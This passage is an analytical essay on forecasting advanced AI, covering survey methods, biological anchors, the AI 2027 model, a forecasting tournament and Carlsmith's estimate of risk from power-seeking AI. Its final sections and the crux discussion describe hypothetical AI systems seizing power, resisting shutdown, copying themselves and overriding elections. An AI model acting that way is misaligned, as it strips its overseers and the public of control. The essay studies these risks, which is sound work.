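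Some arguments that advanced AI will end in disaster list many things that will change once AI systems become more capable than people, and conclude that engineers are very unlikely to have prepared for all of them. Someone could have argued in the same way that no program would ever make pictures people like, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Programs now do all of these, because learning to draw one thing well helps with the others. The comparison is imperfect, because the developers of those programs had many failed attempts to learn from, while the pessimists are worried about mistakes that nobody would get a chance to correct. The pessimists may therefore be right that the chance of success is low, but they need to show why success at one task would not make success at the others more likely. The debate over Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise estimate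 of the risk from power-seeking AI involves a similar disagreement, with the roles reversed.

### Checking a breakdown

A forecaster can check her conditional probabilities by judging the last few stages together. Silver could have imagined that it was mid-March, that Trump was well ahead in delegates and that most of his rivals had dropped out, and then asked how likely Trump was to win. If his answer was much higher than 25%, at least one of the last two numbers was too low. Writing down the 25% in advance would also have let him compare it with events as the stages passed.

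Asking what would best explain success at the early stages also helps. If one explanation, such as a candidate being stronger than he looks, would make all the later stages easier, the forecaster should first split the problem into a strong-candidate case and a weak-candidate case. She can then multiply the stages' probabilities within each case and average the two results.

For each step, she should ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If it could, she needs to add the other route, as the prediction markets did for a contested convention. She should also break down the opposite outcome in as much detail. If listing the ways to succeed gives a 60% chance of success and listing the ways to fail gives a 90% chance of failure, her numbers depend on how she asked the question, and she has to work out which of them she believes.

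When a decision depends on the answer, a forecaster should set her threshold before she starts, as Kaufman did, and then vary the most disputed number to see whether the decision changes. If it does, she should spend her remaining time on that number, since adding more stages would not settle it.

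## Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

Silver knew within a year how his forecast had turned out, but people who forecast when AI will be able to do all human work have no result to learn from yet. Some ask experts for a date, and others calculate one from trends. The dates from both methods have since moved by a decade or more.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The surveyors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

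Some respondents estimated when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when it would have "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

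Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than humans should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 69 years later. All four surveys have a gap like this. The table's 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The newest dates come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, describes this survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

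| Survey taken | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. It may come from the order of the questions. People who got the labour question first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a robot surgeon brings several obstacles to mind, and support theory predicts that this makes a long delay seem more likely.

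Also, only the machine intelligence question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought that automating an occupation requires robots, or requires employers to buy the machines. Any of these could add some years, but fear of disruption seems unlikely to account for all 69.

A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

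This 17-year effect of wording is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. But wording can't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. The surveys are decent evidence that researchers changed their minds. They are poor evidence for any particular date, because most respondents probably had no date in mind until AI Impacts asked for one.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the newest survey replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis, and their answers were over 18 months old when the survey was published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone a good forecaster, which is one reason to set up forecasting panels.

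### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when someone could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Most started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI had to learn. One used all the computation that animal brains had performed over evolutionary history. She then forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. In her model,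 transformative AI becomes affordable when the available computation reaches the amount required.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her full calculation spread the probability over many possible requirements, but a simple version shows which inputs matter:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available now) / log(yearly growth)

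In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander describes advanced AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective computation away, a factor of a trillion. Effective computation grows through both more computation and better algorithms. He says Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the wait is 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years, which gives 2042 when starting from 2020.

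Yudkowsky thought the approach was worthless. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined argument in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had projected strong AI for 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation in a brain is almost no guide to how much an engineer will need, because engineers don't build minds the way evolution did. He concludes that the anchors are arbitrary and that averaging them produces no information. He thinks people can often foresee that a technology will arrive, but can hardly ever say when until it is about two years away. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but that didn't follow from this argument, because arbitrary inputs could also have made them too early.

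He was right to distrust the anchors, but errors in them change the forecast less than one might expect. In the simple version, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years, and by a factor of a thousand, about five and a half. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain learning tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

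The growth rate mattered far more. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's forecasts with real data and found that effective computation had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Putting 10.7 in the formula cuts the wait to under 12 years, which gives a date of about 2032. Cotra had forecast spending and prices well, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

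Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She then lowered the rate because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow test. In the simple version, the study's figure would have given 2038, and the correct figure would have given 2033. Her judgement was defensible, but it moved the input in the wrong direction.

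The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that a model as elaborate as Cotra's could depend on one or two shaky numbers, but he wrongly singled out the falling price of computing and mentioned algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety organisation, had objected that Cotra used single values for important inputs and so understated her uncertainty. If she had given algorithmic progress a wide range, an early date would have looked much less surprising.

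Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The next year Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043. With Crox's corrected inputs, Davidson's version gives a median of about 2030. Alexander considers this a near vindication because it matches what informed people now expect. But transformative AI has not arrived, and agreement with current opinion is a weak test because that opinion moved by twenty years in half a decade.

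### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland and others wrote an accompanying forecast. Their simplest model extrapolated measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

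The model's inputs were the current time horizon, its doubling time, the horizon at which AI could replace human programmers, and a growth curve. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. The authors gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling is quicker than the one before. Growth might follow such a curve because going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

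titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that this choice of curve produced early dates almost regardless of the data. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist, and some arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is:

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

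However large n is, the answer never exceeds 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it starts. The table shows how long it would take before an AI system could do tasks that take a person about 2,000 hours, or a year of work.

| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 11 | 55 | 34 |
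| 3.6 seconds | 21 | 105 | 45 |
| 3.6 milliseconds | 31 | 155 | 48 |

On this curve, an AI system that could manage only tasks lasting a few milliseconds would be little more than a year behind one that could manage tasks lasting an hour, compared with more than eight years on the exponential curve. The data still affect the forecast, because every figure in the last column would double if the first doubling took twice as long, but a modeller who picks this curve has already assumed that the wait will be short.

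titotal also complained that the model's "exponential" option wasn't exponential. It included a further speed-up from AI helping with research, so it bent upwards too. Lifland released a revised model that June, which titotal thought fixed some of the problems but left most of them.

Some readers defended the effort. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, praises the work but argues that imperfect forecasts can still be useful. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance but finds the critique too strict in several places about requiring curves to fit past data. Lifland replied that publishing the least bad model available lets readers see where an estimate came from and lets others improve it. This is a good reason to publish a model, though it gives no reason to believe the date the model predicts.

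The authors replaced the model in December 2025. Isshiki (一色) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site, that the new model accounted for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Its representative dates were May 2031 for AI that could do nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence, roughly four years later than before.

### Stories, model outputs and personal forecasts

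In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. By the time they published it, their medians were later. Many readers still took 2027 to be the authors' best guess.

A story that always picks the most likely next step tends to run too fast. Suppose a project has four stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. The most likely length of each stage is six months, so a story written this way lasts two years. But if the stages are independent, the chance that all four go quickly is only 13%. The median outcome has two slow stages and lasts five years.

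The model's output also differs from what its authors believe, because it leaves out some factors. The AI Futures authors therefore publish all-things-considered estimates, their final forecasts after allowing for those omissions. Each author can also run the model with his own inputs. In late 2025, for example, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, about a year and a half before the date Isshiki reports. That milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

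In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, puts a 25% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His argument from METR's trend supports the early end of that range. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly because some smart people who disagree with him think such dates are possible. He didn't calculate this allowance, but his forecast would have been overconfident without it.

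### How the dates moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a change of judgement about the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. On an exponential curve with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total move.

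By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were admitting in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people still disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. titotal had pressed the point about the curve's shape a year earlier.

They added two other ways to set the model's requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The uplift method extrapolates the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess is 0.5. If that excess doubles every six months, it reaches 8 after two years, and programmers work nine times as fast. Somebody still has to decide how much uplift would indicate an automated coder. The new methods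 made the authors somewhat more confident but hardly changed their forecast dates.

Then, in a November report, METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

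In an earlier check of the story against events, overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. On uplift, the measure closest to what METR was now estimating, progress had reached only 17% of the prediction. Going from 17% to five months ahead so quickly could mean that AI research had accelerated sharply, or that nobody can measure uplift well. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

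Outsiders can't tell from METR's report how much AI is speeding up research. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said the exact speedup was hard to know.

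The reliability of the evidence makes a large difference to how far anyone should move. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one the authors now see. Suppose evidence this strong would appear 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who began at 4% should then end at 25%:

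(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

If misleading evidence of this kind would appear only 1% of the time, the answer is 77%. The AI Futures authors had other evidence besides the report, so they may be justified in updating as much as they did. A reader who can see only the redacted version has less reason to update that much.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating an early date as the baseline. He also thinks many of them are correcting for evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests suggest. He says the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to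 October than *AI 2027* implied. This seriously challenges extrapolating from tests, but Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

### What the models added

The models have not produced a reliable date. Their authors chose the curve, the requirement and much of the growth rate by judgement, and the dates changed when they revised those judgements. A model's date is not independent evidence for its author's intuition, because the model already includes much of that intuition.

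But the models made the mistakes easier to find. A survey respondent who answered 2047 gave critics no reasoning to correct, whereas Crox could replace Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress and see how the date changed. titotal could show that a curve largely determined the result. Writing down a probability for each rate of progress also let Kokotajlo see how surprising the 2026 acceleration was. Someone with only a feeling that AI was coming soon might have thought he had expected it all along.

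Writing numbers down can also show a forecaster that his intuition is less settled than he thought. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, closer to Kokotajlo on when AI would surpass human programmers. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

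## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A long record of past forecasts would help readers decide how far to trust Kokotajlo's and Lifland's judgement. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, began collecting such records in 1984, when he asked officials, journalists and academics to put probabilities on future events. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that they forecast poorly on the whole, though those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

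Tetlock's team later entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. According to Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future*, the team won so easily that the agency cancelled the remaining rounds. The most accurate 2% of participants became known as superforecasters. They answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, and learned the outcomes within a year or two, soon enough to train their intuition on such questions.

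### Two mistakes that good forecasters make

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks most errors come from trusting preconceptions too much or trusting clever models too much. Marc Koehler, a superforecaster and former American diplomat in Asia, made the first mistake. He had worked on China for years but did badly on questions about it, and he did much better on Africa, which he had never worked on. Hickman thinks this is because detailed knowledge makes it easier for people to explain away news that doesn't fit their preconceptions. This is only one case, though she says many superforecasters with a specialism report the same thing.

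Forecasters who try to avoid this mistake can overreact to news instead. In early 2023, Myanmar's military government published election rules and announced tests of new voting machines. Within a month, one platform's average forecast of the chance of an election that year rose from 35% to 58%. No further signs of an election appeared, and by December the forecast was close to zero.

Hickman made the second mistake herself. In September 2022 she estimated the chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, which he did. She listed ways he might go, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. Her answer was 72%, when the average forecast was 94%. Ten independent ways of leaving, each with a seemingly modest 3.2% chance, would produce her figure.

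She now recommends breaking a question down in several ways, averaging the answers with more weight on the breakdowns that make more sense, and then using intuition to settle on a final answer. Averaging matters because two breakdowns of existential risk from AI that she found plausible gave 16.1% and 1.7%. Relying on intuition at the end is harder to defend for that question. A feeling that 28% was too high for Xi's departure could have drawn on years of watching leaders stay in office, but nobody has similar experience with extinction.

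### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological threats about human extinction. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its method in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

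Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the other teams had said. People could revise their forecasts at every stage, and had to explain them. The explanations and arguments came to more than five million words.

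The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, and cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. Few people would work harder for a prize due in 2100, so for the century-long questions the organisers asked for participants' own estimates and added a form of Reciprocal Scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts. In a separate experiment on short-range questions, Karger's team had found that people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and more accurate than people with no incentive. However, the tournament's main results are the participants' own estimates, which carried no financial incentive. The table shows the median estimates at the end of the tournament.

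| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |

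For AI and nuclear war, the figures in the experts' column come from specialists in those subjects.

Experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk from natural causes, for which there is a long record. Their estimate works out to roughly one in two million a year, far below the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from humanity's survival. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to dangers that have no such record.

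The forecasters in each column may not represent their wider group. About 500 people applied to take part as experts, and the organisers chose among them. Some had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The most worried experts may also have been too busy working on the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks were negligible. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians.

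### Why months of argument changed so little

At the start of the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this change. The news changed during those months, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

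Some of the debate was poor. An expert would cite the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, people pointed out facts their opponents had missed, and the opponents changed their forecasts. Karger now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions and given the arguments more structure.

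Even in a good debate, moving an expert from 3% to 0.38% would have taken evidence about eight times as likely to appear if humanity is going to survive AI as if it isn't. Few arguments are that strong, and an expert who has worked on AI risk for years has already heard most of them.

The groups also disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about what would follow. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Sceptics expected regulation, caution about using dangerous systems, and progress in making AI follow human values. These predictions are about how whole societies will behave over decades, so learning one more fact rarely settles them.

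People who gave a high probability for one danger tended to give high probabilities for the others too. They may have been right to, since one danger can increase another. For example, advances in AI could make biological attacks easier. It may also be that some people are more pessimistic than others. The tournament's results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer risk an embarrassing result. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who sincerely expects progress to accelerate would forecast the same way. The same participants also overestimated other people's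 long-range forecasts, which is harder to explain by a belief in acceleration.

### Asking the public twice

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both estimates were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers later showed the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with known probabilities. With these examples in view, the median estimates fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

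The first of these changes is a factor of 600,000, far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters that remained after months of argument.

Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may say 2% because she rarely uses smaller numbers. But the second set of answers may not show what people believed either. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the new lowest probability. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as the list allowed.

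Examples can improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. But she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, and it is much less clear how anyone should compare lightning with human extinction.

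The change in the median also doesn't show how much individuals disagree. Suppose nine out of ten people give a probability of 1 in 30 million and the tenth still gives 2%. The median is 1 in 30 million, but the average is 0.2%, and an expected-value calculation that gives each person equal weight would use the average.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and might change their answers much less. But most research on forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, so a superforecaster's record is little evidence of whether she can tell 0.4% from 0.004%.

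### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

Some critics said the tournament's participants failed to agree because they had to cover too many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI. Eleven were worried about AI risk and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The institute reported that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

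The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. In principle, one crux could account for the whole disagreement. Suppose both sides agree that catastrophe has a 30% chance if AI systems learn to evade shutdown by 2030, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will learn this will put the risk of catastrophe at 24%, and someone who thinks there is a 1% chance will put it at 0.4%. Once they learn the answer in 2030, both will put the risk at either 30% or 0.1%.

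The real participants' best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. The sceptics said that a positive finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave that finding only about a 1% chance, and a negative one would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

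This calculation takes the questions one at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds more, but 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, and nobody could give an estimate for each. People may also be wrong about how they will react. If Yudkowsky is right that imagining a surprise changes minds less than seeing one, real events could bring the two sides closer than they expect.

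The groups disagreed less about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put a 40% chance on AI causing extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates are close partly because they count more outcomes as bad. The groups also disagreed strongly about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

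The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first. The dispute over AI is therefore partly about how far to trust explicit reasoning. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

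### How a tree can find a useful question

McCaslin and colleagues tested conditional trees, which are a more systematic way to look for cruxes. The trees are meant for finding out what evidence forecasters should watch for, not for producing a final probability of disaster.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change that estimate. One suggestion was an early sign of AI systems taking away people's control over their own affairs. This was too vague to judge as having happened or not, so the researchers turned it into a precise question. The answer is yes if, for example, by 2030 AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or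 freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. They expressed it as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn by being told whether AI causes extinction.

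A standard way to calculate such a percentage uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is sure and highest when she is at 50%:

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts extinction at 0.4%. She thinks the event in the question has a 10% chance, and her estimate would rise to 1.5% if it happened. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be about 0.28%, because the two possibilities have to average out to 0.4%. Her uncertainty is 0.0261 now. It would be 0.0779 after a yes and 0.0191 after a no, so she expects it to be:

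0.1 × 0.0779 + 0.9 × 0.0191 = 0.0250

That is about 4% lower than now, so the question scores 4%. If she gave the event only a 1% chance but would still move to 1.5% if it happened, the score would be about 0.35%.

The real question about elections and frozen assets scored 3.55%. For comparison, the researchers had the same superforecasters rate ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest score among these was 0.28%, for a question on whether a research effort to keep very advanced AI under control would succeed. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

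People who post questions on forecasting websites usually aren't trying to predict extinction, so it was easy for the interviews to produce better questions. There were also few raters, who were mostly sceptical and worked quickly. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective response, and a forecaster who waited for that answer would be warned very late.

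### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

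| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved in general, just as Silver's stages share a cause.

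The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. On these questions the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

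Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, and may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

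Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so readers can't use it as the most obvious reason to prefer one group's estimates for 2100. Short-range skill might still help with forecasts over a century. The two sides mostly made similar short-range forecasts in the tournament, so there was little opportunity for accuracy to favour either of them.

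More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. According to an article in Big Think, it will still take 10 to 20 years to begin to learn whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

Until then, Karger suggests testing a decision against both groups' forecasts. Some sceptics in the follow-up thought the choice of forecast hardly mattered for policy, because a 1% risk of catastrophe was already far too high. The choice matters more when someone has to weigh the risk against a benefit. The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of new technology. Rodriguez and Harris report that his results depended heavily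 on which group's forecasts he used.

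## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

The sceptics in the tournament's follow-up on AI doubted that arguments with several steps help to predict the future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the most closely reviewed arguments about AI, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked on her biological anchors.

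Carlsmith's worry starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI system that makes plans, and whose goals differ from what its designers intended, could have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Unlike a melted reactor, it might try to outwit the people containing the damage.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

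| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | This and all earlier premises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Timelines: it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
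| High-impact failure: some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total of about 5% includes a 48% chance that the systems won't be feasible by 2070 or that nobody will have a strong incentive to build them. If they are feasible by then and someone does have a strong incentive to build them, Carlsmith's estimates imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe.

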